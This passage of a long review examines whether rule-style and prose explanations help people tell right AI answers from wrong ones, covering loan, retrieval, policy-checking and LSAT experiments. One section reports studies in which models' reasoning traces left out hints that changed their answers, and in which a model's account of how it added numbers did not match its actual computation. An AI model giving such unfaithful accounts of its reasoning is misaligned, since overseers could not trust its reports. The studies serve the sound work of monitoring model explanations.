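The account fits the poor results for explanations that are hard to use, but it fits anchors less well, because a two-condition rule takes seconds to read. An officer can immediately check that the applicant has 18 accounts and a risk estimate of 74. This confirms that the rule applies, but it doesn't confirm that the applicant will default.

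### When effort does not settle the answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied decisions that are hard because the evidence supports more than one answer. Many real decisions are like this, and extra effort may not help with them. A hard maze is different because it has one right answer, which anyone can find with enough time.

In one experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's prediction. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that counted most for and against that prediction. Like anchors, these highlights showed what the model had used, though they were not rules.

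The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8.

The difficulty is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 0.2 if 84% agree. If the answers are spread evenly over all five professions, *a* is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1. The score measures how obvious an answer seems, so a biography counts as easy even if people agree on the wrong profession.

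On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights accepted slightly more. The change with difficulty was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but only 14 biographies had wrong predictions. The corresponding change in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118).

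An explanation may help when it lets people recognise an error. That would reconcile this result with the maze results, which seem to show the opposite because explanations helped only with the hardest task. In a large maze, a highlighted route lets someone who has not found the exit see an error. In an easy biography, a reader who is sure that the person is a psychologist can see that the model put too much weight on a medical word. In a hard biography, the same highlighted word may look like a good reason for the wrong answer.

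The effort of checking an answer can explain the results for the hard biographies, since that effort is wasted if it cannot settle the answer. It explains the results for the easy ones less well, because people could decide those without help. An explanation should have saved them little effort, yet this is where it helped. Zhang and colleagues had also expected no benefit there. Ease of checking therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and people also need to know enough to recognise an error.

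### Why a correct rule can leave an error hidden

The second insulin experiment shows how a rule can be accurate about a system without helping people correct it. The researchers gave the system some of the wrong thresholds on purpose:

| Factor | Right threshold | Threshold the system used |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exercise, for a lower dose | Over 17 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
| Temperature, for a higher dose | Over 26°C | Over 31°C |
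| Expected tension, for a higher dose | Over 3 | Over 4 |

Suppose the right dose depends only on temperature, and a patient should take a higher dose above 26°C. At 28°C, the system wrongly advises a lower dose and explains that it would have advised a higher one above 31°C. This explanation states the system's threshold accurately and is easy to check against a thermometer, but the patient can't learn from it that the threshold should be 26°C. The patient could work that out only from outside knowledge or from seeing the advice fail on several warm days.

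Anchors have the same limitation, because precision measures agreement with the black box. Suppose 270 of 1,000 applicants have fewer than 23 accounts and a risk estimate below 76. The forest predicts "bad" for about 259 of them, so the anchor's precision is 96%. If only 160 of the 270 default, anyone who treats the anchor as a rule about borrowers will be correct about 59% of the time. An anchor with 99% precision would match the forest's predictions more closely but would not correct the forest's mistakes.

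In the mazes, showing the route was enough to expose a mistake because everyone knew that a route could not cross a wall. A loan application contains no such decisive evidence, but an anchor can still expose an error if the officer knows something that conflicts with it. For example, an officer who knows that the applicant's accounts are missing from the file because of a recent move from another country can see that the prediction rests on a bad entry. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, however, people had the evidence on the screen and still corrected large errors less when they could see the model's workings.

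*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) presents a way to estimate in advance whether an explanation could help. The method measures how much information the explanation adds about the true answer, beyond what people's own judgments already contain. In a re-analysis of an experiment on detecting deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions. In another experiment, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added little that people did not already know, so it is unsurprising that decisions did not improve.

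The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For example, a bank could find the applications its officers judge badly and look for information that separates the applicants who defaulted from those who repaid. The most useful addition might be the share of similar past applicants who defaulted, which an anchor does not include.

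## Producing rules that explain or check a language model's answer

The experiments on rule explanations used models that predict from a fixed set of inputs, such as income and credit history. A language model reads free text, so a rule about its answer needs conditions of another kind. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model whether an applicant meets the bank's lending policy, and it answers no. The bank could put a rule beside this answer in four ways:

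| Method | Example of a rule | What the rule is faithful to |
|---|---|---|
| Test the language model with different documents | "Whenever it has the debt policy and the credit report, it answers no" | The model's answers in the tests |
| Let an interpretable model decide, and have the language model put its rule into prose | "You have fewer than 23 accounts and a risk estimate below 76" | The interpretable model, if the wording is accurate |
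| Check the answer against formal rules | "The policy excludes balances above 60% of the limit" | The policy, if the translation into formal rules is accurate |
| Ask the language model for its own rule | "I reject applicants with high balances" | Nothing, until someone tests it |

Testing the language model and asking it for its rule are the only methods here meant to show what produced its answer. When an interpretable model makes the decision, the language model only writes the text. A formal check tests whether the answer agrees with the policy, so a guessed answer can pass.

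### Rules about the documents behind an answer

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches documents that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt. This lets a bank change its policy documents without retraining the model, but the bank's officers can't see which documents affected the answer. The model can add citations, but it generates those as text too, and they may be wrong.

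Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, find out by removing documents and asking the question again. Let *s* be the set of fetched documents, *t* any selection from it, and *M*(*t*) the model's answer when it gets only that selection. The user also supplies a test *O*, which gives 1 if an answer has some property, such as being right, and 0 if it does not. For a group of documents *s*′, there are two kinds of rule:

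- A **retention rule** holds if *O*(*M*(*t*)) = 1 for every selection *t* that includes all of *s*′.
- An **omission rule** holds if *O*(*M*(*t*)) = 1 for every selection *t* that includes none of *s*′.

A retention rule might be "whenever the model has the debt policy and the credit report, its answer is right." An omission rule usually describes when the answer is wrong, such as "whenever the credit report is missing, its answer is wrong." Both kinds of rule must hold for every selection, unlike an anchor, which may have a few exceptions.

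Suppose the system fetches the debt policy (s1), the applicant's credit report (s2), a staff newsletter (s3) and a leaflet about savings accounts (s4). The model answers correctly only when it has both s1 and s2. The search for retention rules starts with all four documents and works down to smaller selections:

| Call | Documents given to the model | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | Right | Test the groups of three |
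| 2 | s1, s2, s3 | Right | The rule for this group holds |
| 3 | s1, s2, s4 | Right | The rule for this group holds |
| 4 | s1, s3, s4 | Wrong | Skip every smaller selection from this group |
| 5 | s2, s3, s4 | Wrong | Skip every smaller selection from this group |
| 6 | s1, s2 | Right | The rule for this pair holds |

The program can skip some selections. For example, a rule for s1 and s3 would also have to hold when the model has s1, s3 and s4, and call 4 showed that it does not. The two wrong answers rule out five of the six pairs, all the single documents and the empty selection, so the search takes 6 calls instead of 16. It finds four valid rules, but three of them only add documents to the fourth, so the result is {s1, s2}.

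With *n* documents, two of them necessary, this ideal case takes 2^(*n* − 2) + 2 calls. For ten documents, that is 258 calls for the 1,024 possible selections. Finding omission rules takes more work here, because leaving out either necessary document makes the answer wrong. The search would have to consider 13 of the 16 selections for four documents and 769 of the 1,024 for ten.

Rorseth and colleagues measured how many model calls the searches take in practice, using GPT-5 Mini on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that each need facts from two documents. With ten documents, the search for retention rules took about 500 calls on average and the search for omission rules about 250. In the ideal case, the retention search would take fewer calls than the omission search, but here it took more because the model often answered correctly without both documents. Sometimes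 the answer seemed to come from the model's training, despite instructions to use only the documents. In other cases, a supposedly irrelevant document helped. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, some of the extra documents mentioned Beastie Boys songs released before The Shins existed.

Rorseth and colleagues count these unexpected retention rules as errors because they compare the rules with HotpotQA's labels. The rules may still explain the model correctly, since it did answer without the document. A bank would want to know when a model does this, because a model that answers from its training may be using an old policy.

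### Why these rules are hard to use

The number of calls to the model roughly doubles with each extra document. Twenty documents take 262,146 calls even in the ideal case, or about three days at one call per second. Rorseth and colleagues suggest a practical limit of about ten documents. A bank could group documents to make fewer calls, but it would then learn only which group mattered.

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. To see how much this matters, Rorseth and colleagues asked three commercial models each question up to ten times and used the majority verdict. The extra answers hardly changed how well the rules matched the expected ones. However, this test used only five documents, so a rule with two documents had to hold for eight selections, compared with 256 if there were ten documents. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of being right, the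 program will confirm a true two-document rule 92% of the time with five documents, but only 8% of the time with ten. A majority vote would reduce the problem but require more calls. Rorseth and colleagues also suggest allowing some exceptions, as anchors do.

The test *O* raises a different difficulty, because a program can compare short answers word for word but may need a second language model to judge longer ones. In an expert's review, the judge accepted only 0.9% of the wrong answers. But it had the right answer to compare against, which the loan officer does not have, so the officer could only ask which documents lead to the *same* answer.

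The rules may be more useful to the people who maintain the system. Rorseth and colleagues describe a scenario in which a medical chatbot fetches five documents and plays down an effective treatment for long COVID. The search shows that it does so whenever two of the documents are both present. Neither document has this effect alone, so a developer who tested them one at a time would miss the problem.

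Rorseth and colleagues did not test the rules on users. An officer who learns that an answer depends on two of ten documents has less to read, and the maze experiments suggest that people check more when checking is easier. But the rule does not show how the model used the two documents, so the officer still has to work out whether they support the answer.

### Putting another model's rule into prose

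A bank could instead use the FICO rule list to make the decision and a language model to write the letter to the applicant. The rule would then be faithful to the decision, and only the letter's wording could be wrong.

Festa, Della Porta and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Reports*, built a related system for predicting diabetes, but used a black box to make the prediction. They trained four black boxes on the records of 768 people and chose a support vector machine that was right 82% of the time. A neural network was right 83.5% of the time, but its anchors applied to fewer cases. Accuracy on real patients may be lower than 82%, because the researchers added artificial cases to balance the data, and the reported scores suggest that the test cases came from the balanced set.

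For one patient, the anchor was a glucose level above 147.034 and a body mass index above 32.772. ChatGPT 3.5 then turned this rule into prose. Early drafts misdescribed the rule's coverage or repeated it literally, so the researchers revised the prompt. In the fifth and final version, they told ChatGPT to leave out numbers, rules and words such as "model", which produced a phrase like "high blood sugar and weight".

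This is easier to read, but it removes the numbers people need to check a rule. A doctor can compare 147 with a clinical guideline, and a patient can see how far above the threshold they are, but neither can do that with "high". The application also shows a reliability score based on the anchor's coverage. A rule can apply to very few patients and still describe the model correctly every time, so this score could mislead people about which predictions to trust. Festa and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and left user studies for later.

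Rewording can also introduce mistakes. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared fixed template sentences with a GPT-4-series model's rewording of the same explanations. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated explanations of loan and diabetes predictions on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts rated the reworded explanations as less factually correct than the templates (3.82 against 4.54). The laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions.

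The loss depended on what the language model had to reword:

| Type of explanation | Experts' rating of the template | Experts' rating of the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each input | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| What would have changed the prediction | 4.49 | 3.68 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 |
| Written arguments | 4.52 | 4.60 |

None of these explanations was a rule set. The statements about what would have changed the prediction come closest, because they also depend on exact conditions, which the language model sometimes failed to preserve. The very low rating for contributions is partly due to an unusual chart whose direction the language model misread. The experts also hardly agreed about factual correctness, so the averages are rough. Newer models may reword more accurately, but a bank with a three-line rule list could avoid the risk by using templates or printing the rule beside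 the prose.

A program can also check the rewording. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, do this for policies that control who can use which parts of a cloud system. Their program works out an exact description of the requests that a policy allows, and a language model simplifies it. The program then measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a threshold the user sets, the program shows the exact version instead. In a user study, this tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes. The reviewers needed to know what a policy allowed, and an accurate description provides that information. A loan officer also needs to know whether the applicant will repay, which an accurate description of a model's rule may not reveal.

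### Checking an answer against formal rules

If a question has an answer in a written policy, a program can check the language model's answer without knowing how the model produced it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has offered such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks, to all customers since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

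1. A language model translates the policy document into variables and formal rules. For the mortgage policy in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), the variables include the down payment and the credit score. Staff can read, test and correct the rules.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion.
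3. If the translations agree, a solver works out whether the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

The solver can give four main results. The answer is *valid* if it must be true, *invalid* if it must be false, and *satisfiable* if it could be either. The result is *impossible* if the premises contradict the policy.

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, so with 10% tax a senior pays $35.75. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and the chatbot answers no. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents that each cover a dollar of the fee. Using them reduces her discount to 25%, which makes the fee $38.13 before tax. She can buy $9 of credits to cover $15 of this and pay the other $23.13 in cash. With tax, she spends $35.34, which she can afford.

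The solver labels the chatbot's answer satisfiable because it is true if she pays without credits and false if she uses them. The solver also gives an example of each case, so a person can redo the arithmetic. An and colleagues asked two Claude models to judge the same answer, and both accepted it.

### What the 99% figure means

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The service recognised 14.9% of correct answers in An and colleagues' own test, though a customer might conclude from AWS's claim that it recognises nearly all of them.

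Their figure of 99% is for what they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions).

The service checked 563 answers to questions about policy documents three times each, making 1,689 decisions. It wrongly approved an answer ten times, so its soundness was 99.4%. But a checker that approved nothing would score 100%, so soundness has to be read alongside a second measure, as false trust did for the wary loan officer who accepted only five answers.

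The table compares the service with some alternatives from the same test. The last column is discrimination, the rate of approving valid answers minus the rate of approving the others:

| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Wrong approvals as a share of approvals | Soundness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% | 13 points |
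| The same with one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% | 23 points |
| LINC, another logic-based method | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% | 46 points |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for consistency between answers | 976 | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% | 65 points |

An and colleagues defend the low approval rate on the grounds that a company may prefer to send most answers to a person if a wrong approval could cost a customer money. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and the service approves answers at the rates in the table. Of 1,000 answers, it would approve about 134 right ones and two wrong ones. Staff could rely on the approved answers much more than on the chatbot's answers in general, but they would still have more than 860 others to deal with.

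The chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise some of those answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged the revisions, so this increase does not prove that the new answers were right. Some better evidence comes from 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to one of these questions, while four other checkers each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

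All these figures come from the service's developers, who have not published their version of the test data. In an earlier version of the paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result, with 99.2% soundness and 15.6% recall (the share of valid answers approved). Outsiders do not seem to have published any tests of the service. The developers made most of the wrong answers artificially, for example by removing a condition or changing yes to no, and they acknowledge that language models may make other kinds of mistakes.

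### Errors in the translation

The solver's logic is exact, so the ten wrong approvals probably came from errors in translating the policies or the answers. In the developers' study of Ryanair's refund policy, the language model made such an error. It translated the rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but left out the exceptions that appear later in the policy, including one for people whom the airline refused to let board. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the service reported the case as impossible. It also showed the two conflicting rules, so a person could find the fault.

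Before people spent several hours correcting the formal version of this policy, the service approved 11 of 44 valid test answers and two of 18 others. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the others. The test was small, and people had already used about two thirds of its cases while making the corrections.

Some questions needed a decision about what the policy meant. It says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether this includes people who took the delayed flight. Only the airline can decide that, although a language model can guess. Reviewing every rule is also unrealistic for long documents. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

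Using three translations catches errors on which the language models disagree, but misses mistakes that all three translations share. *FOL-Proof* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a translation is faithful only if it is logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the original sentence. Its method certifies a translation if it can derive an equivalent reading, and it can abstain if the result is inconclusive.

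*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for symbolic checkers, answers the objection that a good enough language model could do the checking alone. It argues that a language model would give only a probabilistic guarantee, whereas a sound solver certifies every step it accepts. The solver's guarantee applies only to the formal statements, so if a language model has translated a sentence wrongly, the solver will certify the wrong statement.

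Even with a perfect translation, a valid result covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may mark the claim as valid. It could likewise find that an applicant with an income of $60,000 qualifies under a bank's formal rules, even if nobody has checked the income. The service also doesn't block answers, so the bank has to decide what to do with each result.

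### Rules that a language model states about itself

The easiest way to get a rule is to ask the language model for one. The reply might be that it rejected the applicant because it rejects anyone with a balance above 60% of the credit limit. As Sarkar argues, the model has no record of what produced its answer. The reply could still be accurate, so researchers have tried to test such statements.

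In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That rule gives correct sums but is a poor description of what the network had done.

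Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested reasoning traces the same year. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the remaining cases, a loan officer reading the trace would find reasons for the answer but not the hint that changed it.

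These tests are limited because a trace can leave out a hint and still describe other influences correctly. The questions may also have been easy enough for the models to use the hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that traces are more informative when a model can't do the task without them, because it then has to write out the steps it depends on. The models tested are all well over a year old, so the percentages may not apply to models of late 2026.

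Other evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to choose between options, such as loans or apartments, using randomly chosen weights for each option's features. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what a sensible person would care about. Language models can therefore sometimes describe what drives their decisions, at least after special training, but an officer cannot tell from a single report whether it is accurate.

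A stated rule may also be too vague to predict what the model will do. Vatsa and colleagues found that language models explained access policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies allowed, even when working from their own explanations.

The bank can test a stated rule by measuring its precision, as a program does for an anchor. The bank should also ask the model about applications with balances below 60%, because if the model rejects almost everyone, any rule about rejections will have high precision.

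This takes hundreds of calls, so a bank would do it for a rule the model states often, not for every applicant. For a single decision, the officer can just check the stated limit against the policy and the applicant's balance.

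## Controlled experiments with explanations beside language-model answers

A limited search found no experiment that tested whether showing people a set of rules beside a language model's answer helps them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Researchers have mostly tested explanations in prose, which language models produce by default. Those experiments are still useful because some of the explanations had features that rules can share, such as being short or naming a source.

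### The closest tests of rules

Two experiments combined rule-like explanations with text from a language model, but in both of them the advice came from an ordinary classifier.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. People decided once alone and again after seeing a model's advice, which was right for seven of the ten applicants. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also look at five kinds of explanation, including the path through a decision tree that led to the advice. Depending on their group, they used a dashboard, a chat with fixed menus, a similar chat that also mentioned the factors they had relied on, or a chat with GPT-4, which fetched the explanations and rephrased them.

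| Group | Switched to right advice after a wrong first decision | Kept a right first decision against wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chat with the person's own factors | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

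All four groups that saw explanations gave up correct decisions more often than the group that saw only the advice. The GPT-4 group did so most often, and significantly more than the dashboard group. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the advice-only group, so haste probably does not explain its overreliance. It was also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the factors that most influenced the model.

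The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the decision-tree path, because people could combine it with the other four kinds of explanation. The figures for how often people kept a right decision are also rough. The model gave wrong advice only three times, so each person had at most three chances to resist it.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, used explanations that look more like rules. For each fact about a person, GPT-4 wrote a general statement and then applied it to the case. For someone with ten years of education, it wrote that more education usually goes with higher pay, and that this person was therefore less likely to earn over $50,000. Participants saw a random forest's predictions of income (134 people) or reoffending (150 people), with the statements shown all at once, one at a time, or not at all. Neither accuracy nor overreliance differed significantly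 between these groups.

GPT-4 had the facts of the case and the forest's prediction, but not the forest's calculation. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to explain how each fact could support the prediction, so the statements supported wrong predictions as well as right ones. A loan officer learns little from reasons for refusing an applicant if GPT-4 would have produced reasons for approval just as easily.

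In a second experiment, a program chose which statements to show, and people became more accurate and followed fewer wrong predictions. The program estimated what a person would have decided alone and combined this with the forest's prediction to get a probable right answer. It then showed the statements most likely to move the person towards that answer. When that answer differed from the forest's prediction, it picked statements that would make people less willing to follow the forest. The improvement may have come from this indirect hint about the right answer, and people might have done as well if they had simply seen the program's answer.

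### Explanations that raise reliance in general

In their study of calibration, Steyvers and colleagues also found that people who read language models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people used answers from an invented assistant called Theta. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta gave a prepared answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, both, or neither. In the table, accepting an answer means giving the same final answer as Theta, and discrimination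 is again the difference between the first two columns.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

Discrimination was negative in the first row because the researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often agreed with people's intuition.

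Explanations without sources led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but not significantly. Explanations also made people less likely to have a follow-up question about a wrong answer. They had one for 65% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation or sources, but for only 28% of those shown with an explanation.

To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a wrong answer and asked why it was correct. They produced the explanations for right answers the same way, which kept the style similar. But an explanation that a model writes for a wrong answer it was given may be more or less convincing than one it writes after making its own mistake.

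In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed people predictions that GPT-4o had made, including its mistakes. In one task, the model read facts about a person and predicted whether they had a high income. In the other task, it predicted whether a student would pass a course. It was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. The researchers also asked it for neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. Each of the 320 participants saw one kind of explanation, or only the predictions, and made 20 decisions, learning after each one whether it was right.

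Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance did (p = 0.03). People with neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people without explanations. The most persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language suspicious. People also took much longer to decide when they saw the most persuasive explanations.

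If a model is right 70% of the time, following it more often should improve accuracy slightly. Accepting an extra 5% of both its right and its wrong answers would raise accuracy by only two percentage points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. The explanations may have weakened people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

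Like anchors in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, prose explanations in this experiment did not make people significantly more accurate than predictions alone did. Both experiments included a similar income task and they shared several researchers, but neither compared anchors with prose directly.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

All the explanations so far argued for the answer beside them. Palod and colleagues also tested a two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow these problems but probably not solve them, which let the researchers study how people judge answers they can't work out themselves.

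DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, answered the problems. Each participant judged eight of its answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, a one-sided explanation by DeepSeek V3, or a two-sided explanation by the same model.

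| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The published precision and recall give slightly different values: about 8 points for the answer alone, 17 for the one-sided explanation, and 21 for the trace and the two-sided explanation.

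In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the trace were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw the two-sided explanation. People who saw the trace also accepted about 15 percentage points more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. If the trace had only been persuasive, they should have accepted more wrong answers too. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

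The paper also argues that traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

People distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well with the two best formats. However, the trace helped them accept right answers, while the two-sided explanation was better at helping them reject wrong ones. A bank that loses more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer might prefer the two-sided explanation.

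The groups are too small to establish any of these differences. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if we treat every judgment as independent, the 95% interval for the gain from two-sided explanations over the answer alone runs from about −5 to 34 points. The researchers would have needed about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gain. Half of the judgments were also about the same four problems, so an unusually clear explanation of one of them could have affected the averages.

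People rated the trace as helpful for 56.5% of the answers, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided explanation. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 36% when they did not. They judged answers correctly more often when they found the trace unhelpful (67% against 56%), and most of those answers were wrong. A confused trace may therefore help by warning people that an answer could be wrong, and a fluent explanation written afterwards would remove that warning.

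Two-sided explanations may also do harm. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, 80% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 62% with the two-sided explanation. These subgroups were very small, but an argument against a right answer could well make a knowledgeable person doubt it. Among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time, 47% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 64% with the two-sided explanation.

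### Law-school logic and visual puzzles

The best result for explanations from a language model comes from Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 university students ten four-option logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct and four incorrect. The students were divided into groups of 20 that differed in what else they saw. Error recovery again means replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one.

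| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. About 16 of these points came from accepting more right answers, and the other eight from correcting more wrong ones. The group that saw these explanations was also the only one to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. Merely persuading people to follow the model could not have achieved this, because someone who always follows the model scores exactly 60%.

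The researchers' prompt may be important. It asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about each of the four options, describing its content and how it related to the argument, rather than to defend the chosen answer. When ChatGPT-5 chose the wrong option, its explanation therefore also discussed the right one. A student could compare the four comments and notice that a rejected option was a better answer. This is closer to a two-sided explanation than to the one-sided explanations in the other experiments.

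The same prompt also asked for the probabilities, which were much less useful. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the number gave students no reason to doubt it. A sentence about each option at least gave them something to compare with the question.

The accuracy result is large enough to take seriously despite the small groups (p < 0.001), but the evidence on error recovery is weaker. Students corrected 38 of 80 wrong answers with ChatGPT-5's explanations and 22 of 80 without them, a difference of 16 decisions on four questions. The paper also reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, probably because of a copying error, so the strength of the statistical evidence for recovery is unclear. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes.

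Explanations did not have this effect on visual puzzles. In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students worked out the missing picture in a grid, first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale (p = 0.010). The explanation was either a heatmap or a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and these averages combine the two.

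A second puzzle experiment compared separate groups of 20 students. Students working alone got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and those with AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities were not significantly better than the AI's answer alone. Students with Claude's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw another model's probabilities. However, the overall difference in recovery between the groups was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

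Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit logic questions better than shape puzzles. A student can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to turn a sentence about shapes back into a picture. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different models and prompts. The puzzle prompt asked Claude only to explain the option it thought best, so the puzzle explanations were one-sided, unlike the logic explanations. An experiment that gave both one-sided and balanced explanations for the same logic questions could separate these causes.

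The same difference may help reconcile the logic result with those of Kim and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues. In their experiments, the text beside a wrong answer gave only reasons to accept it, unless the model's output happened to contain a contradiction. Comments on every option and two-sided explanations both gave people something to weigh against the answer.

### Sources

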